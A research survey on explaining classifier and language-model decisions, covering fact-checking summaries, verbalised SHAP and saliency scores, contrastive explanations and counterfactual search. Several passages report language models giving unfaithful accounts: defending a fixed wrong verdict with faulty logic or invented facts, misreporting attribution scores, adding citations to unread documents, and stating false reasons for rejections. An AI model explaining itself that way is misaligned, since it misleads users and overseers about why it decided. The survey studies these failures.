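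One fact-checker had predicted that an AI system would summarise the evidence without arguing from it to the verdict. The ratings partly supported this prediction. One QRAFT article gave the amount of carbon dioxide from burning fossil fuels but did not connect it to the disputed question of whether the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is natural. This is the missing step between evidence and label that Tan described, and a summary can omit it even when every sentence is true.

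*The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026) set article writing as a competition task. Truong and Tian came third of nine teams with a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model the verdict so that it would write towards a known conclusion. The scoring covered agreement with the human article, the accuracy and completeness of citations, and coverage of the supplied evidence. Their advantage over the organisers' baseline came almost entirely from coverage, 0.90 against 0.33. To help raise coverage, a program added citations after the model had finished writing, including some to documents the model had never received. Truong and Tian acknowledge that these citations do not reflect real engagement with the sources. The citations in such an article therefore do not reliably show how the article was written, let alone how the verdict was reached.

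Giving a model the verdict it must explain is reasonable when a human fact-checker reached that verdict, but a classifier's verdict may be wrong, and the model may defend it anyway. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (Devasier, 2026) tested this on LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model, which fills in the words of an answer in any order instead of from left to right. Devasier fixed a wrong verdict in place and let the model write the justification around it. In 44% of cases, the justification contradicted the verdict and supported the correct one. In the other 56%, the model defended the wrong verdict, mostly through faulty logic and sometimes with invented facts. When the verdict was not fixed, the model settled on one within the first few steps, before completing the justification, even if the prompt asked for the justification first.

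### Whether the cited evidence decided the label

To test whether a classifier depends on the evidence in a summary, researchers have to change the evidence and run the classifier again. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*. They asked each model for a label and its supporting sentences, deleted those sentences, and asked again, for four rounds. A model that depends on the evidence should switch to "not enough information". The table shows the share of its original accuracy that each model kept on FEVER claims. A lower share means greater dependence on the evidence.

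| Model | Accuracy kept after one deletion | After four |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 25% | 2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on claims with evidence | 89% | 89% |

The figures after one deletion overstate the problem, because other sentences in the document may support the same label. This is much less likely by the fourth round. Fine-tuning raised Llama's initial accuracy from 83% to 96% but made its labels almost independent of the sentences it cited. Deng and colleagues attribute this to knowledge stored in the model's parameters. A simpler cause may be that ordinary fine-tuning never taught the model to answer "not enough information", because they left out claims with that label. When they added training examples with the evidence removed, the fine-tuned model kept less than 1% of its accuracy after one deletion.

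If a model predicts the same label after the cited sentences are deleted, those sentences were not necessary for the label. The model may still have used them the first time, since it could use evidence when it is present and fall back on memory when it is absent. But a reader given a summary of those sentences would expect the label to change without them, and for most of these models it often would not.

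The fact-checkers in *Show Me the Work* (2025) disagreed about whether explanations should follow the model's process or their own. *Same Verdict, Different Readers* (2026) adapts explanations to individual readers and uses an automated auditor to check them against the evidence and the verdict. Two explanations of the same verdict can pass the audit with different evidence, as long as each has enough. This is sensible for justifying a verdict, but two such explanations could not both be complete accounts of what one classifier relied on.

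### Turning scores into sentences

The other kind of summary starts with the classifier. *Saliency Map Verbalization* (Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues, 2023) describes it as two functions. An attribution method e takes a text W and a model m and produces one score per word, S = e(W, m). A verbaliser v then turns the text and the scores into sentences, v(W, S). The verbaliser has no access to the model, so it can be faithful only to the scores. The paper calls this "explainer-faithfulness", which is separate from whether the scores are faithful to the model.

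A sentence for every word would be unreadable, so the verbaliser has to choose which words to mention. Feldhus and colleagues measure this selection by coverage, which is the sum of the absolute scores of the mentioned words divided by the sum for all words. Suppose "1932" scores 0.55, "1934" scores 0.50 and the absolute scores of the remaining words add up to 0.35. A sentence that mentions only the two years has a coverage of 1.05 / 1.40, or 75%. Coverage doesn't measure whether the sentence describes the words' effects correctly. "The years 1932 and 1934 counted against the label" would also have a coverage of 75%, even though both scores are positive and the years therefore counted towards the label.

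The study compared two verbalisers. One finds groups of nearby high-scoring words and puts them into fixed templates, such as "The words … and … are most important". The other gives GPT-3.5 the predicted label and the text, with each word's score in brackets after it, and asks for a brief explanation of the prediction. Ten people with a background in computational linguistics saw film reviews (two possible labels) and news articles (four), each with one type of explanation. They tried to guess the label that a BERT classifier had given each text, and rated each explanation's helpfulness from 1 to 7.

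| Explanation | Reviews: correct guesses | Reviews: helpfulness | News: correct guesses | News: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap (words coloured by score) | 90.8% | 4.73 | 79.8% | 5.26 |
| Template | 87.5% | 4.46 | 79.5% | 4.65 |
| GPT-3.5 | 94.1% | 5.80 | 77.6% | 5.63 |

People rated GPT-3.5's explanations the most helpful and the easiest to understand on both tasks. But on news articles, people who read them guessed slightly less accurately than people who saw a heatmap. The advantage on film reviews may have little to do with the scores. The researchers removed the label and close synonyms from GPT-3.5's text, but a phrase such as "the reviewer enjoyed these aspects of the movie" still reveals the label.

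GPT-3.5 also misreported the scores. A negative score here means that a word counted against the predicted label, but in more than a quarter of the film reviews GPT-3.5 misinterpreted negative scores, often as negative sentiment. It described "group" and "growth" as important in a news article where they had some of the lowest scores, and it once changed "good premise" to "bad premise". In 90% of the news explanations it added associations between the words and the topic that may be true but are not in the scores.

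Feldhus and colleagues also trained a second language model to predict BERT's label from the explanation alone. On news texts, it was right 92% of the time with template explanations and 69% with GPT-3.5's, the reverse of the order in the human ratings. The comparison may be unfair because the GPT-3.5 figures, unlike the template figures, are consistent with testing on only the small sets of texts from the human study, which deliberately included many of BERT's mistakes.

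### Checking the verbaliser

Newer systems mostly work with tables of data, such as loan applications, and use SHAP, an attribution method that averages each item's contribution over many combinations of the others. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, added an automatic check. One language model writes a narrative about the four most important items. A second extracts each item's stated rank, direction and value, and a simple program compares these with the SHAP table. The first model then revises the narrative to fix any errors. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, three rounds reduced the number of unfaithful narratives by 90%. The check doesn't cover the reasons the first model adds for why an item mattered, which are much of what makes a narrative convincing.

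A verbaliser can also introduce bias. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had five language models explain unfavourable decisions about credit, education and employment. The classifiers had never received protected attributes such as sex or race. When the prompt disclosed these attributes, the language models gave some groups, typically those that have historically faced discrimination, less explanation or a more negative one. In one condition, the researchers changed only the protected attribute in the prompt. The scores and the classifier's decision stayed the same, so any effect came from the verbaliser. Withholding the attributes removed most of these differences, but not differences in accuracy, which arose because data values that prompted plausible but false statements were more common in some groups.

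Templates avoid most of these problems. *MorphoSHAP* (2026), a method for image classifiers, uses them instead of a language model to keep its text faithful to the scores. But the text is less readable, and it can still overstate what the scores show. One template in Feldhus and colleagues' collection begins "The model predicted this label, because", a causal claim that the scores may not justify. For example, high scores for both years would not establish that the classifier had compared them.

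### Errors inherited from the scores

All these checks assume that the attribution is correct. In *NEURON* (2026), a clinical system, the generated narratives mention factors that account for 94% of the total SHAP attribution, and they score 0.81 on human-centred criteria, compared with 0.56 for the raw SHAP values. Both results would be the same even if the SHAP values misrepresented the classifier.

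*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP scores for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of altering those features directly. In two set-ups, the correlation between the size of the score and the size of the effect was only 0.26 and 0.28. For the direction of the effect, it was −0.05 and −0.16, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. The result may not carry over to highlights, which mark words rather than internal features. Where it does, a sentence that correctly reports whether SHAP counted a feature for or against a label gives the reader almost no information about which way the feature pushed the model.

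A fluent verbaliser can also hide a problem that the raw scores would reveal. GPT-3.5 tended to leave out high-scoring function words such as "the", which readers would not expect to matter. If an attribution for the bridge claim gave its highest scores to "the" and "in", a heatmap would look strange enough to make a developer investigate, but a verbaliser that mentioned only "1932" and "1934" would remove that warning.

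## Contrastive explanations: why this label rather than that one

A contrastive explanation gives the reason a classifier chose one label, called the fact, rather than another, called the foil. In the bridge example, the fact is "refuted", and the foil is either "supported" or "not enough information". A sentence such as "The years 1932 and 1934 had the most influence on the label" isn't contrastive, because it doesn't mention a foil. The idea of contrastive explanation comes from philosophy, where Peter Lipton published an influential account of it in 1990. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) brought it to the attention of AI researchers with a review of more than 250 publications, mostly from philosophy and psychology. Its main finding was that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they don't mention the alternative.

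### Citing a difference

Lipton's central requirement is the Difference Condition, which Miller (2018) uses as the basis for a formal model in *Contrastive Explanation*. To explain why P happened rather than Q, we have to cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q's not happening. Lipton's *Making a Difference* gives the example of the philosopher David Lewis, who went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford. An invitation from Monash explains this only if Oxford did not invite him too. Lewis's wish to be near good friends was also a cause of his trip, but it doesn't explain why he chose Monash over Oxford, because he had good friends in both places.

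Likewise, the presence of an opening date in the evidence about the bridge can't explain why the label is refuted rather than supported, because a classifier that compares dates needs an opening date for either label.

A foil shortens an explanation because the explanation can leave out everything the fact and the foil share. If a classifier labels a picture as a crow, a full explanation would mention the beak, feathers, wings, feet and colour. Someone who asks why it chose "crow" rather than "magpie" already knows that the picture shows a bird, and Miller points out that a good answer would mention only differences, such as the magpie's white colouring.

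The shorter, contrastive answer can also be more useful. Lipton imagines a car belching black smoke. A complete explanation of the smoke would include many conditions that the engine also needs to run normally, so removing one of them might just stop the car from working. An explanation of why the car is smoking rather than running normally is much more likely to identify the fault.

A contrastive explanation needs a specific foil. According to Miller's account of Lipton, answering "Why P rather than not P?" still requires giving all the causes of P. Miller also warns that a complete explanation of each label does not amount to a contrastive explanation, because the reader still has to find the difference. Some philosophers deny that every why-question has a foil. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller discusses, argue that people sometimes just want to know how something came about.

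A contrastive explanation compares the model's output with an alternative output, called the foil, whereas a counterfactual is an alternative input. The contrastive question "Why refuted rather than supported?" can be answered with a counterfactual that changes the year in the claim to 1934, but "because the years differ" also answers it, without constructing a new claim. The system MiCE takes the counterfactual approach, searching for small edits to the input that produce a chosen foil.

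### The difference between two labels inside a classifier

Lipton acknowledged that his account is easiest to apply when there are two actual cases to compare, such as two patients, only one of whom fell ill. A classifier's decision about one claim is a single case, and the foil never happened. However, the classifier computes scores for both the fact and the foil from the same internal numbers. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) used this to define the difference between two labels exactly.

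A neural classifier turns its input into a list of numbers, h. Its last layer has a list of weights, w, for each label, and the label's score is the dot product w · h, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The classifier prefers the fact to the foil when

w_fact · h > w_foil · h, or equivalently (w_fact − w_foil) · h > 0.

Let u = w_fact − w_foil. Only the part of h that lies along u affects the choice between these two labels, and a projection extracts it:

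(u uᵀ / uᵀu) h = ((u · h) / (u · u)) u

Any direction v perpendicular to u satisfies v · w_fact = v · w_foil. It contributes equally to both scores, so removing it leaves the gap between them unchanged.

Suppose a classifier assigns professions to biographies using three features: medical vocabulary, dental vocabulary and signs of work experience. One biography has feature values h = (2, 1, 3). The weights are (1, 1, 1) for dentist, (1, 0, 1) for surgeon and (−1, 0, 1) for accountant, so the scores are 6 for dentist, 5 for surgeon and 1 for accountant.

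| Foil | u | u · h | u · u | Projection of h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | (0, 1, 0) |
| Accountant | (2, 1, 0) | 5 | 5 | (2, 1, 0) |

Contrasting dentist with surgeon leaves only the dental vocabulary, because medical vocabulary counts equally for both professions. Contrasting dentist with accountant leaves the medical vocabulary as well. Work experience supplies half of the dentist score but drops out of both projections because it has the same weight for all three professions.

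The projection doesn't show how much each feature contributed for a particular input. A biography with h = (1, 3, 3) would have the same projection, (2, 1, 0), and the same 5-point lead over accountant, but dental vocabulary would contribute 3 of those points, compared with 1 in the original biography. To find out what matters in a given text, researchers also have to change the text, or the information in h, and measure the effect.

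### How much a word separates two labels

Jacovi and colleagues measure this effect with

δ = p_fact / (p_fact + p_foil) − q_fact / (q_fact + q_foil),

where p stands for the probabilities before the change and q for those after it. Dividing by the sum of the two probabilities removes the influence of all other labels.

In the bridge example, deleting "1932" lowered the probability of *refuted* from 0.90 to 0.35. Suppose the probabilities after the deletion are 0.05 for *supported* and 0.60 for *not enough information*. Then δ = 0.90/0.94 − 0.35/0.95 = 0.59 against *not enough information*, and δ = 0.90/0.96 − 0.35/0.40 = 0.06 against *supported*. So "1932" seems to matter a lot to why the model chose *refuted* rather than *not enough information*, but very little to why it chose *refuted* rather than *supported*.

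The small value is misleading because the mismatch between the years separates refuted from supported. Deleting "1932" removes the mismatch but doesn't create a match. If the classifier compares dates, replacing "1932" with "1934" would give a much larger δ against supported. An explanation can therefore depend on the kind of change as well as the foil. Jacovi and colleagues mostly removed information and left an extensive comparison with replacement to later work.

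Their experiments on NLI used RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT. Earlier research had found that such models tend to predict entailment when all the content words of the hypothesis also appear in the premise. Jacovi and colleagues removed information about this overlap from h and calculated δ for predictions of entailment. δ was 0.433 against neutral but only 0.006 against contradiction, so word overlap helps the model choose entailment over neutral but hardly affects its choice between entailment and contradiction. This fits the model's predictions, since it labelled 29% of pairs with full overlap as contradiction and only 6% as neutral. An explanation without a foil would show only that overlap favours entailment.

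The removal method deletes only information that a linear classifier can detect in the last layer, so a small δ does not rule out influence in earlier layers. The method gave inconclusive results for negation words, which models associate with contradiction. To test these words, two of the researchers rewrote hypotheses by hand, adding a negation without changing the meaning. The added negation favoured contradiction over entailment (0.195) more than over neutral (0.051).

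A foil can also expose bias between similar labels. On BIOS, a dataset of biographies with 27 professions, removing gender information gave a δ of 0.804 for paralegal against attorney, the largest value for any pair. In the data, 9% of paralegals and 62% of attorneys were men. Masking names and pronouns instead gave an average δ for paralegal of 0.105 against attorney and 0.0002 against composer. A developer who looked only at the average effect over all foils could easily overlook the problem.

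### Contrastive gradients for the next word

Foils should matter more when there are more alternatives. A language model chooses each word from tens of thousands, and an ordinary feature attribution mixes together the evidence for that word over all the others. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives an example in which GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary methods usually give the highest score to the last word, "from", which calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" would also fit. The contrastive explanation highlights "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when the foil is "walking". "Stop" presumably favors "barking" over "walking" because people usually try to stop something unpleasant.

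Yin and Neubig adapted three attribution methods by replacing the score of the predicted word, q(target), with the difference q(target) − q(foil). For the method known as gradient × input, the contrastive score of an input word with numerical representation x_i is

S*(x_i) = ∇[q(target) − q(foil)] · x_i,

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to x_i. The gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, so this is simply the word's ordinary score for the target minus its ordinary score for the foil. If "from" scored 3.0 for both "barking" and "crying", its contrastive score would be zero. If "dog" scored 2.0 for "barking" and 0.5 for "crying", its contrastive score would be 1.5. Contrastive erasure performs the same subtraction but measures each effect by blanking out the word and running the model again. The third method uses the size of the gradient and gives no direction.

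The tests of these methods used pairs of sentences that differ on one point of grammar. After "Many teenagers were helping", for instance, "themselves" is correct and "herself" is not, because "teenagers" is plural. Contrastive scores generally ranked the decisive word higher than ordinary scores did, especially when it was far from the predicted word. This is stronger evidence that the explanations are plausible than that they are faithful, since GPT-2 may rely on a different cue from the one a linguist would mark.

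More direct evidence comes from a study in which 10 graduate students in machine learning saw the beginning of a sentence and two possible next words, and guessed which word GPT-2 had given a higher probability. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Explanation | Correct guesses | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | – |
| Gradient × input | 64.0% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.6% | 63.9% |
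| Erasure | 63.1% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 64.9% |

Yin and Neubig report that contrastive explanations significantly improved accuracy for both methods, after adjusting for differences between participants and word pairs. But the gain was only 12 or 13 more correct guesses out of about 800 per condition. When GPT-2 had ranked the wrong word higher, students with contrastive explanations were right only 52% of the time. The only large difference was in how useful people found erasure. These results concern predictions about the model, not whether contrastive text helps people make their own decisions.

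### Sentences that compare two answers

All these methods produce scores, which somebody still has to put into words. *Prompting Contrastive Explanations for Commonsense Reasoning Tasks* (Paranjape, Michael and colleagues, 2021) used a language model to write the contrast directly. In one example, a person who wants a sweet snack has a bag of peanuts and raisins, and the model has to say which they ate. A good explanation is "Peanuts are salty while raisins tend to be sweet."

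The system uses templates, such as "P are __ while Q are __", based on common patterns in human explanations collected for 250 questions. It inserts the two answer options for P and Q, and a language model fills in the blanks without information about which answer is correct. GPT-2 then scores each answer together with the completed sentences. The system therefore generates the explanation before it predicts, and the explanation describes a difference between the options without favoring either.

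Without any training on the tasks, GPT-2 scored 54.8% on Winogrande, a set of sentence-completion problems, and 62.6% on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks. Contrastive explanations from the largest version of T5 raised these scores to 60.3% and 73.4%. An earlier method, in which the model generates clarifying questions and answers to them, reached 55.1% and 69.5%. On questions with five options, where the system had to compare every pair of answers, contrastive explanations raised accuracy only from 37.2% to 38.1%.

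Human raters found 43% of the contrastive explanations for Winogrande helpful, compared with 23% of the explanations from the clarifying questions. They judged only 43% of the contrastive explanations factually correct. An explanation can have the right contrastive form and still be false, as in the explanation that Dennis is a vegetarian while Ian is a carnivore, when the input mentions only a dish of intestines.

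The template makes it easy to test whether GPT-2 uses the contrast. Paranjape and colleagues swapped the two options in the explanations, so that peanuts became sweet and raisins salty. If GPT-2 relied on the explanation, it should often have changed its answer, but accuracy fell only from 60.3% to 57.6% on Winogrande and from 73.4% to 69.5% on PIQA. Some explanations were too vague or irrelevant for the swap to matter, but raters thought the swapped version favoured the other answer in 67% of cases on Winogrande and 59% on PIQA. The contrast therefore influenced GPT-2's answers, but probably much less than a reader would assume.

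A further test shows that the sentences contain useful information. The researchers fine-tuned the system on Winogrande and replaced the names of both options with placeholders, so that GPT-2 could not use what it had learned about them. The system scored 63.2% when the explainer also received only placeholders, and 70.4% when the explainer received the real names. When both models received the real names, it scored 79.1%.

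### Whether people explain contrastively

Contrastive methods usually rest on the claim that people themselves explain things by contrast. Paranjape and colleagues found some support for this when they asked 10 people to answer 100 commonsense questions and explain their answers in any form they liked. The explanations explicitly compared the two options in 76% of the Winogrande cases and 64% of the PIQA cases. But these questions present two options, which invites comparison.

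Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, tested the claim on 100 biographies of people in five medical professions. Some crowdworkers marked the words that showed why a person was, for example, a surgeon. Others marked the words that showed why the person was a surgeon rather than a physician (the foil). Crowdworkers given a foil marked 4 words on average, compared with 8 for those without one. In one surgeon's biography, people marked "medical degree" only when there was no foil. Otherwise the foil made little difference, since agreement between the two groups was about as high as agreement within each.

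The researchers then compared the human markings with feature attributions from RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5. Contrastive attributions matched the contrastive human markings no better than ordinary attributions did. Over all professions, their agreement scores usually differed by no more than 0.06, where 1 is full agreement. The two kinds of attribution also correlated with each other, at about 0.9 for RoBERTa and 0.75 for GPT-2, but only 0.4 to 0.6 for T5. On sentiment tasks with two labels, the correlation was above 0.99, probably because only one foil is possible.

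Eberle and colleagues conclude that people do not necessarily explain contrastively. Their results weaken the case for contrastive highlights in tasks with few labels, but are less damaging to the theory. It predicts that a foil should shorten an explanation, and in this study the foil shortened explanations by half. The comparison with models could not detect this effect, because the researchers cut each attribution to the number of words that people had marked. Highlights also express contrasts such as "salty while sweet" poorly, because these often depend on knowledge that is not in the text. And people who answer a question without a stated foil may still have one in mind. Eberle and colleagues suggest that results could differ for tasks with hundreds of closely related labels.

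### Inferring an unstated foil

When the bank robber Willie Sutton was asked why he robbed banks, he replied that banks were where the money was. The questioner wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than not robbing at all, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places. Similarly, when a user asks a system "Why refuted?" without saying which label they had expected, the system may explain a different contrast from the one the user had in mind.

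Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, studied how people infer the missing foil. They wrote 15 short scenarios, in each of which somebody does something and another person asks why. In one, Sally opens a window when she could have turned on the air conditioning. About 50 people chose which of three foils the questioner had in mind. Three other groups of about the same size judged the alternatives in different ways:

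| Question put to the group | Correlation with the chosen foils |
|---|---|
| What could happen next? (before learning what happened) | 0.58 |
| Which alternative is closest to what happened? | 0.62 |
| What could have happened instead? | 0.82 |

Besch and Gerstenberg infer that people work out the foil by considering what the questioner would have expected, given what actually happened. For example, learning that Sally opened the window makes it more natural to consider other ways she could have cooled the room. The high correlation may partly reflect the wording, since asking what could have happened instead is close to asking for a foil.

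The researchers gave the same tasks to four language models, all well behind the current frontier. Llama-3.1-70B's most frequent choice matched the most frequent human choice in 12 of the 15 scenarios. GPT-5.2 matched in 10, Mistral-7B in 6 and Qwen2.5-7B in 5, the average expected from random guessing. The models had to answer with a single letter, so they could not reason in writing first. Even for the two better models, judgements about what else could have happened predicted the chosen foils much less well than they did for people.

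Besch and Gerstenberg recommend that people state the foil when they ask a chatbot a why-question. A classifier has a fixed set of labels, so its interface could ask the user to pick the foil from them. Using the second most probable label as the default foil would be risky. In the bridge example, that label is "supported", with a probability of 0.06, but a user could just as easily have expected "not enough information", with a probability of 0.04.

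### Supplying the fact that a model called missing

Language models often explain a choice by citing what a rejected option lacks. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested such reasons by adding the missing fact and asking again. Each model received a question and several candidate answers, each with a short profile. It chose one, then named a rejected candidate and what was missing from that candidate's profile.

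In a pilot study, about 32% of the specific reasons were false because the fact they described as missing was in the profile. Models gave specific reasons for only 21% of questions unprompted, compared with 73% when asked directly, so most of the reasons in the experiment exist only because Rastogi asked for them.

In one case, the question was which of two films had the director who died later. Llama-3.1-8B chose one of them. According to its explanation, it ruled out a third film, *The Hole in the Wall*, because the profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence saying that the director had died in 2010, Llama switched to *The Hole in the Wall*, even though the question wasn't about that film. The added sentence was false, but the test concerns only whether the omission affected the choice.

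Any added sentence might affect a model's output, so the experiment included two controls. One added an irrelevant sentence of similar length to the same profile, and the other added the same two sentences to the profile of a candidate the model hadn't mentioned. Rastogi ran the experiment with four candidates on two separate sets of three models, and with six candidates on the first set.

The table compares how often each change made a model switch to the edited candidate. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and the p-values in brackets are adjusted for the twelve comparisons.

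| Comparison | Original models, four candidates | Other models, four candidates | Original models, six candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact vs irrelevant sentence, rejected candidate | **3.57 (0.021)** | 1.67 (1.00) | 2.13 (0.149) |
| Missing fact vs irrelevant sentence, unmentioned candidate | 2.83 (0.243) | 3.25 (0.245) | **4.40 (0.017)** |
| Rejected vs unmentioned candidate, missing fact | 1.89 (0.243) | 0.83 (1.00) | **2.04 (0.035)** |
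| Rejected vs unmentioned candidate, irrelevant sentence | 2.11 (0.349) | 1.22 (1.00) | **4.00 (0.0008)** |

The best evidence that the stated reasons matter is that in 25 cases only the missing fact made the model switch to the rejected candidate, while in 7 cases only the irrelevant sentence did. The ratio is 3.57 (95% confidence interval 1.54 to 8.26), and the result remains significant when any one of the three models is left out. But the net difference is 18 cases out of about 380, and neither of the other two runs gave a significant result for this comparison.

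Rastogi designed the experiment mainly to detect an effect of the missing fact on the unmentioned candidate. That comparison failed in the first run. It succeeded with six candidates, but only because of one model, Mistral-7B. The result for the missing fact's location (2.04) is also fragile, because it loses significance without the cases in which the model only ranked the rejected candidate lower and didn't say that anything was missing.

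The most significant result, which has nothing to do with the stated reason, is that with six candidates, an irrelevant sentence was much more likely to make a model switch when it was in the rejected candidate's profile than in the unmentioned one's. The rejected candidate was usually the model's second choice and began with about twice the probability, so a small disturbance might have changed the answer. Rastogi could check this explanation properly only for Llama, and the result was inconclusive.

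In a separate measurement of the models' probabilities, the missing fact raised the rejected candidate's probability in all three runs by 3 to 4 percentage points more than the irrelevant sentence did. This makes an effect of content more credible than the choices alone suggest. But with six candidates, the irrelevant sentence raised the probability less for the rejected candidate than for the unmentioned one, the opposite of its effect on choices.

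Besides being relevant, the sentences with the missing fact came from other profiles for the same question and read more naturally in their new place than the irrelevant ones. In the third of cases where the two sentences were closest in how naturally they read, the odds ratio fell from 3.57 to 2.00 and was no longer significant. The findings also depended on the program that extracted the models' choices. An early version often recorded as the model's choice a candidate it had just rejected, and would have produced six significant results instead of four.

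A model can have several reasons for rejecting a candidate, so the stated reason may have been one of them even if the model keeps its answer after receiving the missing fact. A changed answer is not conclusive either, because the models answered the edited question without seeing their earlier answer. Rastogi accepts that the experiment cannot show whether the stated reason caused the original rejection.

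## Counterfactual explanations found by search: what change would alter the label

To find a counterfactual explanation, a program edits the input, runs the classifier on each edited version and keeps the smallest edit that changes the label. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, who study models that write counterfactuals for their own predictions, give the standard definition:

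x' = argmin d(x, x') subject to f(x') ≠ f(x)

Here f(x) is the label of the original input x, and d(x, x') is the distance between x and its edited version x'. An edit is valid if it meets the condition on f, and minimal if the distance is small. If the reader has a particular foil in mind, the condition becomes f(x') = foil. The earlier bridge counterfactual, "The bridge opened in 1934", has the foil "supported" and differs from the original claim by one word.

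### Why text is harder than tables

To find what would change a loan decision, a program can raise the applicant's income in small steps until the score crosses the threshold. Text can't be changed gradually, because no word is halfway between "bridge" and "tunnel". The program has to replace whole words, and there are too many possible replacements to try them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a five-word claim has about 250,000 versions that differ in one word and 25 billion that differ in two. Nearly all of them are nonsense, and a classifier's label for nonsense reveals little about how it labels ordinary text.

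Distance is also harder to define. "The bridge opened in 1934" and "The bridge opened two years after 1932" mean the same thing, so they are equally far from the original claim if distance is based on meaning. If distance is the number of words changed, the first is one word away and the second is three. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that no single measure captures similarity between texts, so they report both an edit distance and a measure of similarity in meaning.

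### Removing words until the label changes

The first method for text avoided most of these difficulties by only removing words. Martens and Provost (2014), in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, worked on a problem from online advertising, where companies want to keep their adverts off pages with adult content. If a classifier blocks a page, its owner may demand to know why. Their explanation is a set of words E that meets three conditions:

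- All the words in E occur on the page.
- Removing all of them changes the label.
- Removing only some of them does not.

One explanation for an "adult" label consisted of the words "welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "enter", "bdsm" and "adult". "Welcome" is less obviously related, but adult sites often greet visitors with a page that asks them to confirm their age.

The search first removes each word on its own and records how far the classifier's score falls. It then takes the most promising word or combination, tries removing each of the other words along with it, and repeats. Once removing a combination changes the label, the search skips all larger combinations that contain it.

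For a linear classifier, which adds up one contribution per word, Martens and Provost prove that this method finds an explanation with the fewest possible words. Suppose a page scores 5 points above the threshold, and its most influential words contribute 3, 2.5, 2 and 1 points. Removing the top two takes away 5.5 points and changes the label, which removing any single word could not do. For other classifiers, the search may miss a smaller explanation.

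They tested a linear classifier on web pages with a vocabulary of 73,730 words. With a limit of 30 words per explanation, the search found explanations for 76% of the pages that the classifier had correctly labelled "adult" and 90% of those it had wrongly labelled "adult". The smallest explanations averaged 15 and 9 words, respectively. A general list of the classifier's most heavily weighted words would have needed more than 2,000 words to cover even half of the pages.

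Removing words can only explain labels that depend on something being present. Martens and Provost point out that a page usually doesn't receive the "adult" label just because it contains none of the countless combinations of words that would have triggered it. In the bridge example, deleting "1932" changes the label from "refuted" to "not enough information", but no deletion is likely to produce "supported", so the search has to insert a year to get that label.

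### The legal case for counterfactuals

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) approached counterfactuals through European data protection law. They argued that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains no binding right to an explanation of an automated decision, and that companies have an interest in keeping their algorithms secret. A company can give a counterfactual without disclosing how its system works. For example, a bank could tell an applicant who earns £30,000 that it would have approved the loan if they had earned £45,000. This could help the applicant understand the decision, contest it or get a better result next time.

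In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case of a customer who was denied a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check (C-203/22). It held that the GDPR entitles people to an explanation of how such a system used their data, and added that it might be enough to tell them to what extent different data would have led to a different result.

To find a counterfactual with the target score y', Wachter and colleagues minimise

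λ(f(x') − y')² + d(x, x'),

where f now stands for the score and not the label. The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises moving away from the original. The program raises λ until the score is close enough to y'. For the distance, they suggest adding up the changes to all features, after dividing each change by how much that feature typically varies. This tends to produce counterfactuals that change only a few features.

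An example from Wachter and colleagues shows how much the explanation depends on the distance measure. A small neural network predicted law students' first-year grades from their college grades, entrance exam score and race. It predicted a slightly above-average result for a student with a college average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39. They asked what would have made the prediction exactly average. With a distance that ignored the features' different scales, the answer was a college average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. After they adjusted for scale, it was 3.0 and 34.0. The first answer suggests that college grades made the difference and the second that the exam did, although the student and the network were the same.

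The search also produced impossible values for race, such as 0.3, where the data contained only 0 and 1. Wachter and colleagues solved this by running the search once for each permitted value. Text has the same problem at every word, and each word position can take tens of thousands of values.

### MiCE: a language model that proposes the edits

Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, used a second language model, T5, to produce edits that read well. To train it, they took texts from the classifier's training data and masked the 20% to 55% of words in each text for which the classifier's score for the label had the largest gradients. They then put the label in front of the text and trained T5 to restore the missing words, so it learned what kind of words fill the gaps in, say, a negative film review.

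To explain a prediction, MiCE puts the foil in front of the text instead and searches as follows:

1. Mask the words with the largest gradients.
2. Have the editor fill the gaps in 15 different ways, and run the classifier on each result.
3. If the label changes to the foil, try again with fewer words masked. Otherwise, mask more. The search tries four different shares, between 0% and 55%.
4. If nothing has worked, keep the three versions with the highest probability for the foil and start another round from these, up to a maximum of three rounds.

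After the first round, each round can require 180 candidate texts, and a film review takes about 15 seconds on average.

The table shows the results for three classifiers based on RoBERTa. Fluency compares how well a language model predicts the edited text and the original, and a score of 1 means it predicts both equally well. The last column is for an editor that learned from randomly masked words.

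| Task | Validity | Words changed | Fluency | Words changed, random masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (2 labels) | 100% | 17.3% | 0.981 | 25.7% |
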